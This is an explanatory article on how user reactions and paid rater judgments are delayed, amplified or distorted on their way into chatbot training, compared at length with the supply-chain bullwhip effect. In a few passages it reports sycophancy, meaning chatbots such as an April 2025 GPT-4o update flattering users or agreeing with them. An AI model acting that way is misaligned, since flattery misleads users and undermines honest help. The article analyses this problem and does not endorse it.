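# Amplification, delay and distortion of human feedback between users, vendors, raters and AI labs

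## How a user's reaction becomes a training signal

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build a chatbot in two broad phases. First, a model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to be useful, so in the second phase, called post-training, the company adjusts it towards the answers people want. Much of the evidence about what people want comes from users, who click a thumbs-up or complain, and from workers the company pays to judge answers. This evidence is usually called human feedback.

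Feedback seldom goes straight from the person who reacted to the engineers who train the model. It usually passes through outside companies that recruit workers, workers who follow written rules, and programs that turn the workers' judgments into numbers. Each handover can delay the feedback, strengthen or weaken it, or change its meaning. Supply chains have a similar problem called the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than the sales that prompt them and the swings grow from shop to wholesaler to factory. Evidence on whether and where something similar happens to human feedback is scattered, and no public study appears to follow the same piece of feedback from a user, through an outside company, into a trained model.

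### One conversation in Project Lily

Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes the programme based on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation and sometimes with a summary of the user's past uses of the chatbot. The contractor writes a summary of what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to one guide, "an excellent response should understand the user's intent" and give accurate help in a clear and suitably warm style.

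A user's verdict can be lost when a contractor summarizes what the user wanted. Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and writes, "Can you fix this? It's due tonight." ChatGPT rewrites the whole letter, but the user only wanted the typos corrected and closes the window in annoyance. A contractor who later opens the conversation can see the prompt but not the annoyance, and "fix" could mean either correcting typos or rewriting. If the contractor writes down "wants a stronger letter", the most thorough rewrite will probably get the top rating, and OpenAI will receive the opposite of the user's verdict. A follow-up message such as "no, just the typos" would have corrected this.

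The user's verdict is not always the better guide, though. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert raises a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy (flattery or agreement with whatever the user already believes). An outside reader has less reason to enjoy the flattery, and the Lily documents show contractors working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. But contractors judge answers against a reconstruction of the user's wishes, and nobody checks that reconstruction with the user at any of the three stages.

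### From a judgment to a changed model

Raters are people paid to compare, score or criticise answers. A vendor is the company that recruits and manages them for an AI lab, and the guideline is the raters' written instructions. Details of how OpenAI uses the Lily ratings are not public, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually plain account of its general method, which is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

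Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. For the cover letter, a rater might write a reply that corrects five typos, points out one clumsy sentence and leaves the rest alone. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar replies to similar prompts more likely.

Labs also collect preference comparisons, largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In a preference comparison, the rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt, such as a light correction and a full rewrite, and marks which is better. As Lambert points out, this judgment is only relative. The model can learn from it even if both answers are wrong or both are fine.

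A lab cannot put every answer that a model produces during training in front of a rater. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. A common way to tie the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula from statistics, in which *r* stands for an answer's score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

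Only the difference between the two scores matters. It should be zero if raters split evenly between the light correction and the rewrite, and about 1.1 in the rewrite's favor if three raters in four prefer the rewrite.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to the cover-letter prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If raters mostly read "fix" as "improve", the model becomes more likely to rewrite whole letters, including ones no rater saw, and the annoyed user may return to find that it rewrites even more than before.

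Any score that steers the model in this way is a reward signal, and labs combine several. OpenAI lists questions such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the result, so setting them also means deciding whose feedback counts and how much.

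### Three paths into training

A feedback path is the sequence of people, companies and programs that a reaction passes through before it changes a model. Each stage of the path is a layer. Paid ratings take one path, user signals take a second that goes directly to the lab, and safety reports take a third. A user signal is anything a user does that shows approval or disapproval.

When a user on the direct path gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The lab thus gets plenty of context but often has to guess which part the user was rating. It can use the rating as a reward signal or as evidence about a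 finished candidate model. To gather such evidence, OpenAI gives new versions to a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare two versions, and looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns before deciding on a launch. This second use affects which model people get but doesn't train the model.

Conversations enter the safety path in several ways. Automatic classifiers flag them, users report problems, and the Lily guideline tells raters to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns". At Google, specially trained teams review what users submit. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, submitting feedback also sends the last 24 hours of chats as context, even if the user has turned off saved activity. The technology site The Stack reported that OpenAI sends human reviewers some conversations that suggest a risk of harm, and may then pass them to the police.

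Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which detects misuse and enforces against it. A safety report can therefore improve a filter around the chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. Anthropic keeps the text of flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

The table below combines partial descriptions by the three labs, press reports and Lambert's account of vendor contracts. No lab is known to run exactly this sequence. Some entries in the last column are inferences from what the next layer receives.

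| Path and layer | What comes in | Decision | What goes out | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: user | An answer | Click a thumb, complain, rephrase or leave | A thumb and the conversation around it | The reason, unless the user types it; the views of silent users |
| Direct: lab's data team | Thumbs and conversations | Which of them may go into training | Examples without account names | Business customers' data, by default at OpenAI |
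| Direct: training and launch teams | Examples, totals and usage patterns | How heavily to weight them; whether to launch | A reward signal or a launch decision | The individual cases behind the totals |
| Paid: lab | User conversations, or goals for the next model | Which prompts to send; what counts as a good answer | Tasks and a guideline | Conversations that nobody selects |
| Paid: rater | A prompt, several answers, the guideline | What the user wanted; which answer is best | A summary, ratings and criticism | The user's own verdict; other readings of the prompt |
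| Paid: reviewer | A rater's finished work | Whether it follows the instructions | Accepted work | Rejected work |
| Paid: vendor | Accepted work | Whom to assign; when to deliver | Weekly batches | Raters' doubts that have no place in the agreed format |
| Paid: lab's data team | Batches | Which data are good enough | Preference comparisons | Poor data, more of it from early batches |
| Paid: reward model | A prompt and an answer | None by a person; the program computes a score | One number | Written reasons; often the strength of a preference |
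| Safety: user, rater or classifier | A conversation | Whether to flag it | A flagged conversation | Harm that nobody flags |
| Safety: reviewers | A flagged conversation | Whether it breaks the rules or shows danger | Enforcement, a referral or a training example | Cases that look harmless |
| Safety: training team | Confirmed cases | Whether to change a filter or the chatbot | An updated filter or model | Details that fit none of the filter's categories |

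### Instructions travel the other way

Before any rating begins, the lab and the vendor agree on a guideline, which Lambert describes as intricate and full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor's raters work from it, and the people who check the raters have separate instructions. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work and check for forbidden use of AI, among other things.

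This makes ratings harder to interpret than they look. If a lab instructs raters to reward warmth, high scores for warm answers show that the raters followed the instructions, but they are weak evidence that users like warmth.

Raters may also know very little about what their work is for. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI to do their own former jobs, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who took work through the vendor Mercor. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model it was or what the project was for. Several hundred people were inventing questions that a user might ask, writing ideal answers, and listing detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Workers at a later stage reviewed the results. The project stopped two days after Katya started. On the next one, Katya judged conversations for tone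 and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The conversations seemed to be real, and many were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

Only the second job began with a user. In the first, raters relied on their own ideas of a user, so there was no original reaction to preserve or lose.

### Who works this way, and what is not public

The arrangement is common among the large American labs. Mercor employed two of the contractors who spoke to Cox about OpenAI work, and an internal document put some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand contractors. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor customers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that the company works directly with labs on training and evaluation, but does not name them. Meta has hired reviewers of real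 chatbot conversations through two platforms, Alignerr and Outlier, which belongs to the vendor Scale AI, according to Smith (2025) in *Fortune*. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also names Surge, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as intermediaries that supply such workers to AI companies. Google says that its reviewers, who include service providers' staff, assess whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones.

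Anthropic also uses many raters. In a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, describes partnerships with "data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on a company risk report, reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model as well as rate fixed sets of answers, so the feedback collected this way probably also includes many prompts that raters made up.

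Training directly on user data is just as widespread. A study led by Jennifer King examined privacy policies and found that six leading US companies feed user inputs back into their models (Stanford University, 2025). Anthropic says the training mix for its recent model Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from feedback or bug reports.

Little is public about what happens to the data inside the lab. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores developers on openness. For its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic confirmed that it uses internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", but declined to name the vendors. The centre gave Anthropic no credit for disclosing its current instructions to raters or what raters earn. CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies in general score poorly on openness about how they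 acquire data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all its human preference data and the methods for collecting it. Lambert also says the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. An outsider can therefore establish that most of the layers in the table exist, but mostly has to guess how much weight a lab gives each path and how often the paths conflict.

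### Distortion, amplification, attenuation and delay

Distortion is any change in a signal's meaning or relative strength as it passes through a layer. In the cover letter case, for example, a complaint about too much rewriting became a preference for thorough rewriting.

Amplification is a distortion that makes a difference or swing larger as it passes through a layer. For example, 55 of 100 raters might prefer the warmer of two answers, and the trained model might then give the warmer kind 90 times in 100. OpenAI believes something like this contributed to its overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025.

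Attenuation is the opposite of amplification: a difference in the feedback shrinks as it is passed along. Some early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and Lambert notes that the developers then reduced each mark to a plain A or B to train the reward model. Strong and slight preferences for A therefore received the same label.

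Delay is the time a signal waits in a layer or along a whole path. In Lambert's example of a smaller vendor contract, worth about $500,000, ratings arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the team hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. A judgment a rater makes on Monday may wait until the next delivery and then again for a training run. Lead time is the time between acting on a signal and seeing the result. It matters even if every judgment arrives intact, because the lab is meanwhile deciding things such as how many more ratings to order and what to ask for.

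## How orders grow more variable along a supply chain

Shops, wholesalers and factories also have to place new orders before they see the results of their last ones. Logistics executives at Procter & Gamble (P&G) once examined the orders for Pampers diapers at each step of the supply chain. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and sales in shops varied only moderately. Distributors' orders varied much more than the executives expected, and P&G's own orders for materials from suppliers such as 3M varied even more. P&G called this the bullwhip effect, presumably because a small flick of the handle makes the end of a whip swing widely.

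Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, give this example and a similar one from Hewlett-Packard (HP). A reseller's orders for an HP printer varied more than its sales of that printer, and the printer division's orders for chips varied more still. HP could not see the reseller's sales at the time, so it planned production from the exaggerated orders. This led to problems such as surplus stock, long backlogs and overtime.

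Researchers usually measure these swings by their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If a shop sells 90 and 110 packs in alternate weeks but orders 80 and 120, its sales have a variance of 100 and its orders have a variance of 400. The orders swing twice as widely as the sales, so their variance is four times as large.

### A chain without a bullwhip effect

In a more mathematical paper, *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), the same three researchers begin with a retailer whose orders vary exactly as much as its sales. The retailer checks its stock once per period and orders from a supplier under four conditions:

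- Past sales do not change the retailer's forecast, for example because average demand is constant.
- The supplier can always deliver any quantity, after a fixed lead time.
- Placing an order costs nothing beyond the price of the goods.
- The price stays the same.

The retailer's best policy is then to restore its stock, including goods on the way, to the same level every period. If it sold 107 packs in the last period, it orders 107 now. Each order equals the previous period's sales however long the goods take to arrive, so delay alone does not make orders more variable than sales in this model.

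Lee and colleagues then drop the conditions one at a time, and each time orders become more variable than sales. This gives four separate causes, none of which requires anyone to make a mistake. The same conditions can help judge whether a different kind of chain, such as a feedback path at an AI lab, should behave similarly.

### Demand signal processing

Most retailers do use past sales to forecast. If sales jump this week, the retailer takes this as a sign that next week will be busy too. It orders enough to replace what it sold, plus some more for the extra customers it now expects. Lee and colleagues call this demand signal processing, and they model demand as follows:

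D_t = d + ρD_(t−1) + u_t

Here D_t is demand in period t and d is a constant. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between demand in one period and the next. The last term, u_t, is a random shock with an average of zero, independent of earlier shocks. If ρ is 0.5, half of any departure from average demand carries over into the next period, on average. The retailer knows all this, and its goods arrive ν (nu) periods after it orders them. Its best order, z, is:

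z = D_0 + [ρ(1 − ρ^(ν+1)) / (1 − ρ)] × (D_0 − D_−1)

D_0 is demand in the period that has just ended, and D_−1 is demand in the period before. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and demand has risen from 100 to 120. If goods arrive at once, the retailer prepares for one period, in which it now expects 10 more sales than before, so it orders 120 + 10 = 130. If goods take two periods to arrive, it prepares for three periods, in which it expects 10, 5 and 2.5 extra sales, so it orders 120 + 17.5 = 137.5. If demand then falls back to 100, the same reasoning leads it to order only 82.5. Orders have then ranged from 82.5 to 137.5, while sales have ranged only from 100 to 120.

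Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this. If ρ is between 0 and 1, orders have a larger variance than sales, and the variance of orders increases with the lead time. Dividing the paper's expression for the variance of orders by the variance of demand gives a ratio that is easier to work with:

Var(z) / Var(D) = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(ν+1))(1 − ρ^(ν+2)) / (1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 and no lead time, the ratio is 1 + 2(0.5)(0.5)(0.75)/0.5 = 1.75. With a lead time of two periods, it is 1 + 2(0.5)(0.875)(0.9375)/0.5, or about 2.64. Measured by standard deviation (the square root of the variance), orders vary about 32% and 62% more than demand, respectively. At this correlation, the ratio approaches 3 from below as the lead time grows, because each shock fades and hardly affects what the retailer expects in the distant future.

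The retailer behaves sensibly throughout. The problem begins when the supplier treats an order for 137.5 as a measure of what customers want. If the supplier bases its own forecast on that order, the swings grow again at the next stage.

The proof assumes that the retailer can return surplus stock for free, which is unusual in such models. Lee and colleagues argue that the assumption may not matter much if average demand is large compared with its random variation and both the lead time and the correlation are small, because the retailer would then rarely want to return anything.

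### Re-estimating demand that never changed

If ρ is zero, Theorem 1's ratio is exactly 1, because this week's sales contain no information about next week's and the retailer knows it. But a real retailer has to estimate average demand from its sales records, and this is enough to make its orders swing.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter, and in the related article *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), study a retailer who estimates demand by averaging sales over the last p periods. Each time a new sales figure comes in, the retailer updates the average and raises or lowers its target stock to match. If demand in each period is independent of demand in the others, the orders, q, satisfy:

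Var(q) / Var(D) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

L is the lead time, counted so that L = 1 means goods ordered at the end of one period arrive by the start of the next. This corresponds to ν = 0 in Theorem 1. The two sides are equal if the retailer keeps no safety stock, which is extra stock that depends on how uncertain its forecasts seem.

A shop with L = 3 that averages its last five weeks of sales shows where the formula comes from. True average demand is always 100 packs a week. One week, by chance, the shop sells 120. This replaces a 100 in the average, which rises from 100 to 104. The shop wants enough stock for three weeks, so it raises its target by 12 packs and orders 132: the 120 it sold plus 12 to meet the higher target. Five weeks later the 120 drops out of the average and the target falls by 12, so the same chance rise in sales causes a second swing in orders, to only 88 packs after an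 ordinary week of 100 sales.

In general, each week's sales enter the orders twice, with a weight of 1 + L/p when they are new and −L/p when they drop out of the average. Because sales are independent from week to week, the variance ratio is the sum of the squared weights, (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which expands to the formula above. The ratio is 2.92 for this shop and would be about 1.35 if the shop averaged 20 weeks instead of five, but the shop would then take longer to notice a real change in demand.

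Chen and colleagues also allow for correlated demand, which multiplies the terms after the 1 by (1 − ρ^p). Positive correlation therefore reduces the amplification, whereas in Theorem 1 there is no amplification without correlation. The results differ because the retailer in Theorem 1 responds correctly to real information about the future, while the one using a moving average responds partly to chance. If sales in nearby weeks are similar, the figure entering the average tends to be closer to the one leaving it, so the average changes less. A supplier who sees only the orders can't tell which kind of retailer it is dealing with.

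### The rationing game

When a product is scarce, the manufacturer often divides what it has in proportion to what each customer ordered. Suppose two shops each need 100 printers but the manufacturer has only 100 in total. If both order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 200, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. Both shops therefore have a reason to order more than they need. If both order 200, each gets 50 again, but the manufacturer sees orders for 400 printers when the shops need only 200.

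Lee and colleagues analyse ordering under a possible shortage as a game between identical retailers who order before anyone knows how much the manufacturer can produce. They prove that in equilibrium, when no retailer can do better by changing only its own order, each orders at least as much as it would if supply were unlimited. Retailers exaggerate their orders when demand is high and a shortage seems possible, but have little reason to when demand is low. This raises the peaks in orders and leaves the troughs about the same, so the variance increases.

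When HP could not meet demand for its LaserJet III printer and rationed it, orders surged, and managers could not tell real orders from attempts to get a bigger share. After HP lifted the limits, many resellers cancelled their orders. Surplus stock and unnecessary capacity cost HP millions of dollars. A rumour of shortage may sometimes be enough to inflate orders. In October 1994, retailers increased their orders for IBM's Aptiva computer because they expected to get less than they asked for, and IBM did not know how many of the new orders reflected actual customer demand.

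### Order batching

If placing an order costs money, it makes sense to place fewer, larger orders. P&G estimated that each invoice to its customers cost between $35 and $75 to process, and trucking companies charge less per item for a full truck. Habits and deadlines have a similar effect. Many companies run their planning software once a month, and salespeople rush to close deals before the end of the quarter. Lee and colleagues mention a study of US Navy recruiters who signed up more recruits around the time of their own evaluations.

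The effect of ordering in batches depends on whether customers order at the same time. Suppose 20 shops each sell an average of 10 packs a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and each orders every five days. The supplier receives orders for an average of 200 packs a day. If the shops spread out their orders so that four order each day, the standard deviation of the supplier's daily orders is about 13, the same as for the shops' combined daily sales. If each shop's ordering day is random, it is about 90. If all 20 order on the same day, it is about 400, because the supplier gets orders for roughly 1,000 packs on one day and none on the next four.

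In the paper's general formulas, N shops each average m sales per day and order every R days. Batching adds m²N(R − 1) to the variance if the ordering days are random, and m²N²(R − 1) if all the shops order together. Lee and colleagues say that ordering together is common in practice, and mention manufacturers that get more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

No retailer in this model has changed its forecast or exaggerated its needs. The orders add up to exactly what customers bought, and a supplier who averaged them over a full cycle would get the correct average demand.

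### Price variation

When prices fluctuate, retailers stock up while they are low. Lee and colleagues consider a retailer whose supplier switches at random between a high price and a low one. The retailer's best policy is to set a target stock level for each price. In their example, it restocks to 100 units when the price is low. When the price is high, it orders nothing until its stock falls below 30, then orders only enough to return to 30 until the next discount. Customers buy at the same average rate throughout, but the supplier receives one large order, then none for several periods, then a series of small ones.

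Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of transactions between manufacturers and distributors in the American grocery industry involved buying ahead of need, usually because of a special offer. They also describe a soup manufacturer whose sales were already seasonal because people eat more soup in winter. Its shipments to distributors varied far more than sales in shops, largely because of promotions that the manufacturer and distributors had set up themselves.

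### The beer game

Lee and colleagues conclude that companies should change how the chain works, because even perfectly rational managers would produce a bullwhip effect in the existing one. Other research attributes more of the effect to the managers. Much of it uses the beer game, a role-playing exercise that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed to teach management students. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) reports an experiment with the game, and *Management Science* published the study in 1989.

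Each team in the game has four players, who run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every simulated week they ship beer to the customer below them and decide how much to order from the supplier above, except that the factory decides how much to brew. The beer takes several weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1.00 a week. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost.

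In Sterman's experiment, customers bought four cases of beer a week at first, and eight a week from week 5 to the end. This single change caused large swings in orders. Factory orders rose from four cases a week to an average peak of 32, an increase seven times as large as the one in customer purchases. The variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of retail orders. Retailers' orders peaked in week 16 on average and factories' orders in week 20, long after demand had settled. Teams ran out of beer, ordered far too much, and ended up with large surpluses.

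Sterman collected 48 games but used only the 11 with reliable records, covering 44 players. The discarded games tended to be slightly more volatile, so the results probably understate the problem a little.

To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a simple rule to each player's orders:

Order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − βSL)

S is the beer in stock, minus any the player owes. SL, the supply line, is beer the player has ordered but not yet received, and S′ is the player's target. The player tries to close a fraction α of the gap each week. The important number is β, the fraction of the supply line the player takes into account. A player with a β of 1 counts every case on its way, while a player with a β of 0 ignores each case until it arrives. Sterman compares a player with a β of 0 to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first one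 hasn't come yet.

On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variance in orders. The average β was only 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. One player, who ran the factory for a team called Grizzly, had a β of 0 and tried to close about two-thirds of the gap every week. New beer took three weeks to arrive, and in each of those weeks the player ordered most of the missing amount again. The factory's orders rose from four cases to 50, although the distributor's rose only to 20. One careful player can also reduce a swing that others have amplified. The factory player on a team called Suds faced a distributor whose orders reached 50, but counted the whole supply line and passed on a slightly smaller swing.

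Few players saw that they had helped cause this. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a large wave. Many said they could have done better with a more accurate demand forecast.

Teams' costs were on average ten times those of a benchmark that used Sterman's own ordering rule with the best possible settings. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, since Sterman found those settings by simulating the game with its actual demand pattern. Lee and colleagues similarly object that the players did not know how demand would behave, so it was reasonable for them to treat a jump in orders as a sign of future demand, and that the long lead time would have magnified even a rational response.

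Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, tested this by removing the usual operational causes from the game and telling every player the distribution of customer demand, but the bullwhip effect still appeared. Oliva and Gonçalves (2005), in *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, analysed 25 more games and found that the supply line had no significant effect on what players other than the factory ordered. The rational causes are enough to produce a bullwhip effect, but people can also produce one without them.

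It is less clear how far the laboratory results apply to companies. Sterman thinks the likelier problem for real managers is that they can't see their competitors' orders, not that they forget their own. For instance, several firms may each respond to a shortage by building a new factory, without knowing that the others are doing the same.

### How common the effect is

Case studies tend to feature companies whose orders vary more than their demand, so they are a poor guide to how common this amplification is. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) looked for it in the quarterly accounts of 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008 (the paper's table of summary statistics lists 4,297). About two-thirds of the firms showed amplification. The variance of a firm's orders exceeded that of its demand by 15.8% on average, with a median of 6.7%.

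This average is much lower than the 75% in the worked example for Theorem 1, and lower still than the swings in the beer game. It is also the amplification from a single firm, and a chain of several firms could amplify more. Amplification varied widely across firms, with a standard deviation nearly three times the mean, and 35% of firms did not amplify at all. Manufacturers amplified by 19.6% on average and wholesalers by 17.8%, while retailers had no significant average effect.

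An earlier study by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. It compared variation in the goods flowing into whole US industries with variation in what those industries sold. Wholesale industries amplified variation, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. The results depended heavily on whether the data included seasonal variation, such as the rush before Christmas. Of 75 industries, 61 amplified variation when seasonal effects were removed, but only 39 did when they were left in.

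Bray and Mendelson think that the two studies differ mostly because one uses data on firms and the other uses data on industries. Random ups and downs at different firms tend to cancel out when added together, but seasonal changes do not, because most firms in an industry have the same busy months. Bray and Mendelson checked this by grouping the firms in their sample into broader and broader industries. The average amplification fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and finally to −1.7%, at which point the effect had disappeared. Weekly data on individual products in *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* similarly show that adding up sales and orders across products, locations or time makes the effect harder to see.

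The choice of what to compare also matters. Bray and Mendelson had no data on who sold to whom, so they approximated demand with each firm's cost of goods sold and orders with its production. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* uses companies' disclosures about their major customers to link 5,494 US buyers and suppliers between 1976 and 2009. The average variability ratio between the two stages was 1.90, or 90% amplification. This comparison is probably closer to what most people mean by a bullwhip effect, though it covers only relationships important enough for a company to disclose.

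### When firms smooth instead

A firm can instead smooth its production by letting its inventory absorb the swings in demand. It produces more than it sells in quiet months and less than it sells in busy ones, so its orders vary less than its sales. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm smooths when changing production is expensive, but lets production swing to keep its stock steady when having too much or too little stock is expensive compared with overtime and idle machines. Goods that keep for a long time favor smoothing, because the firm can hold more of them and does not have to react to every surge.

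Firms also smooth more when they can see a change coming. A toy maker knows Christmas is coming and can start building stock in summer, but if a toy suddenly becomes popular in November, the factory has to rush. In 26 of the 31 industries that Bray and Mendelson studied, the average firm smoothed seasonal variation, but in 30 of them it amplified changes that it learned of less than three months ahead. The most striking case of smoothing was general merchandise stores, whose orders had a variance about 27% lower than that of their sales. Cachon and colleagues likewise found that highly seasonal industries tend to smooth and other industries tend to amplify.

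Early warning does not always prevent amplification, however. Leaving seasonal variation aside, Bray and Mendelson attribute 51% of the average effect to changes in demand that firms saw less than three months ahead, but 30% to changes they could see more than nine months ahead. Average amplification was about a third lower in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994.

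## Testing whether supply-chain theory fits human feedback

Human feedback involves two flows in opposite directions. A lab orders rating work from a vendor, which recruits raters, much as a shop orders from a wholesaler that buys from a factory. Judgments about answers go the other way, from users and raters to the people who train the model. A bullwhip effect could appear in either flow. The amount of rating work could swing more than the lab's need for it, or the model's behaviour could swing more than users' opinions of it.

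Supply-chain theory applies fairly directly to the amount of work. A vendor can't keep a stock of finished judgments, because raters can't judge answers the lab hasn't sent yet. *Capacity and Backlog Management in Queuing-Based Supply Chains* (Anderson and Morrice, 2002) models a similar two-stage chain, which holds no finished goods, starts work only when an order arrives, and manages its backlogs solely by changing capacity. *The service bullwhip effect*, a study of two real cases, found support for the bullwhip effect in services. Manual rework can make the effect worse in services than in manufacturing, and a lab creates such rework when it sends a poor batch of ratings back to the vendor.

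It is less clear whether the theory explains changes in the judgments themselves. In the table below, "supported" means there is direct evidence from AI feedback. "Plausible" means the conditions seem to exist but nobody has shown the result, and "weak" means an important condition seems to be missing or the case rests on theory alone.

| Cause in a supply chain | Counterpart in human feedback | What would have to be true | What would show it | Verdict |
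|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand signal processing | Several layers each correct for the same complaint | Each layer knows of the complaint and ignores the other layers' corrections | Dated records of corrections that add up to more than the complaint called for | Plausible |
| Rationing game | Labs order too much rating work; vendors overstate capacity; raters overstate confidence | Good raters are scarce, or exaggeration wins work | Cancelled orders once raters are plentiful; claims that later performance doesn't match | Plausible for the amount of work, weak for judgments |
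| Order batching | Ratings arrive in large deliveries | Deliveries bunch together, and teams react to each one separately | Model changes that follow chance differences between batches | Supported for timing, weak for judgments |
| Price variation | Pay and bonuses change | Pay affects how much raters work, who they are or how carefully they judge | Different ratings of the same answers before and after a pay change | Supported for pay changes, plausible for the amount of work, weak for judgments |

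### Several corrections for one complaint

Lee and colleagues use the term "double forecasting" for what happens when a supplier bases its forecast on orders that already include a buyer's forecast. Something similar could happen after users complain that a chatbot flatters them. Suppose 30% of its answers contain flattery and the lab wants 15%. The people who write the guideline tell raters to mark flattery down by enough to remove 15 percentage points. The training team has read the same complaints and increases the penalty for flattery, also by enough to remove 15 points. If the two corrections add up, the next model never praises anyone, and users start to complain that it is cold.

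Part of this has happened. The Project Lily contractors were reacting to the complaint, which Cox notes was so widely known that it featured in lawsuits. The leaked documents don't show whether other teams at OpenAI made the same correction without allowing for the contractors' work. Swings in ChatGPT's tone would fit this explanation, but one team overcorrecting could also cause them. A lab could tell the difference by retraining a model with only one of the corrections.

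*Model retraining and information sharing in a supply chain* (2021) gives some support to the general mechanism. It simulates companies that each retrain their own model for forecasting demand. Uncoordinated retraining produced a bullwhip effect, and the chain performed better when the companies shared a forecasting model. These models predicted sales of goods, but a reward model that a lab retrains on ratings from newly instructed raters is in a similar position, because it learns from the output of a layer that has just changed its behaviour.

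### Exaggeration when raters are scarce

The closest counterpart to the rationing game is a lab that orders more expert ratings than it needs because it expects vendors to run short. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) describes how suppliers of goods build capacity to meet such orders and, like HP, have far too much once the shortage ends.

Scale AI's layoffs in July 2025 look a little like the end of such a bubble, but Meta's investment in the company may explain them better. Scale laid off 200 full-time employees, about 14% of its staff (Goldman, 2025, *Fortune*), only weeks after Meta had invested $14.3 billion in it and hired its founder. "We ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year," its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, wrote in a memo that GovTech quotes, but the quoted passages don't suggest that customers had inflated their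 orders. Droege also complained of "too many layers", so a vendor that appears as one layer on a map may contain several.

Lee and colleagues add that generous cancellation terms encourage buyers to exaggerate their orders, because ordering too much costs them little. Rating projects sometimes end abruptly, like the one that stopped two days after Katya joined. But the terms between labs and vendors are mostly private, so it is hard to say whether labs have this incentive.

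The rationing model covers only buyers, so it doesn't apply to a vendor that overstates its capacity as a seller. A vendor that promises 500 doctors but has 200 will probably deliver ratings late or use less qualified people. This causes delay or error, but not necessarily a larger swing. A rater who marks every preference as strong to seem decisive could amplify a difference, but only if the lab keeps the strength of preferences instead of reducing each one to A or B.

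Labs can check whether raters are overconfident by asking them to judge the same answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test with 75 comparisons. People who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again in 73.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". If a rater's strong preferences were no more repeatable than their slight ones, the lab would have good reason to give both the same weight.

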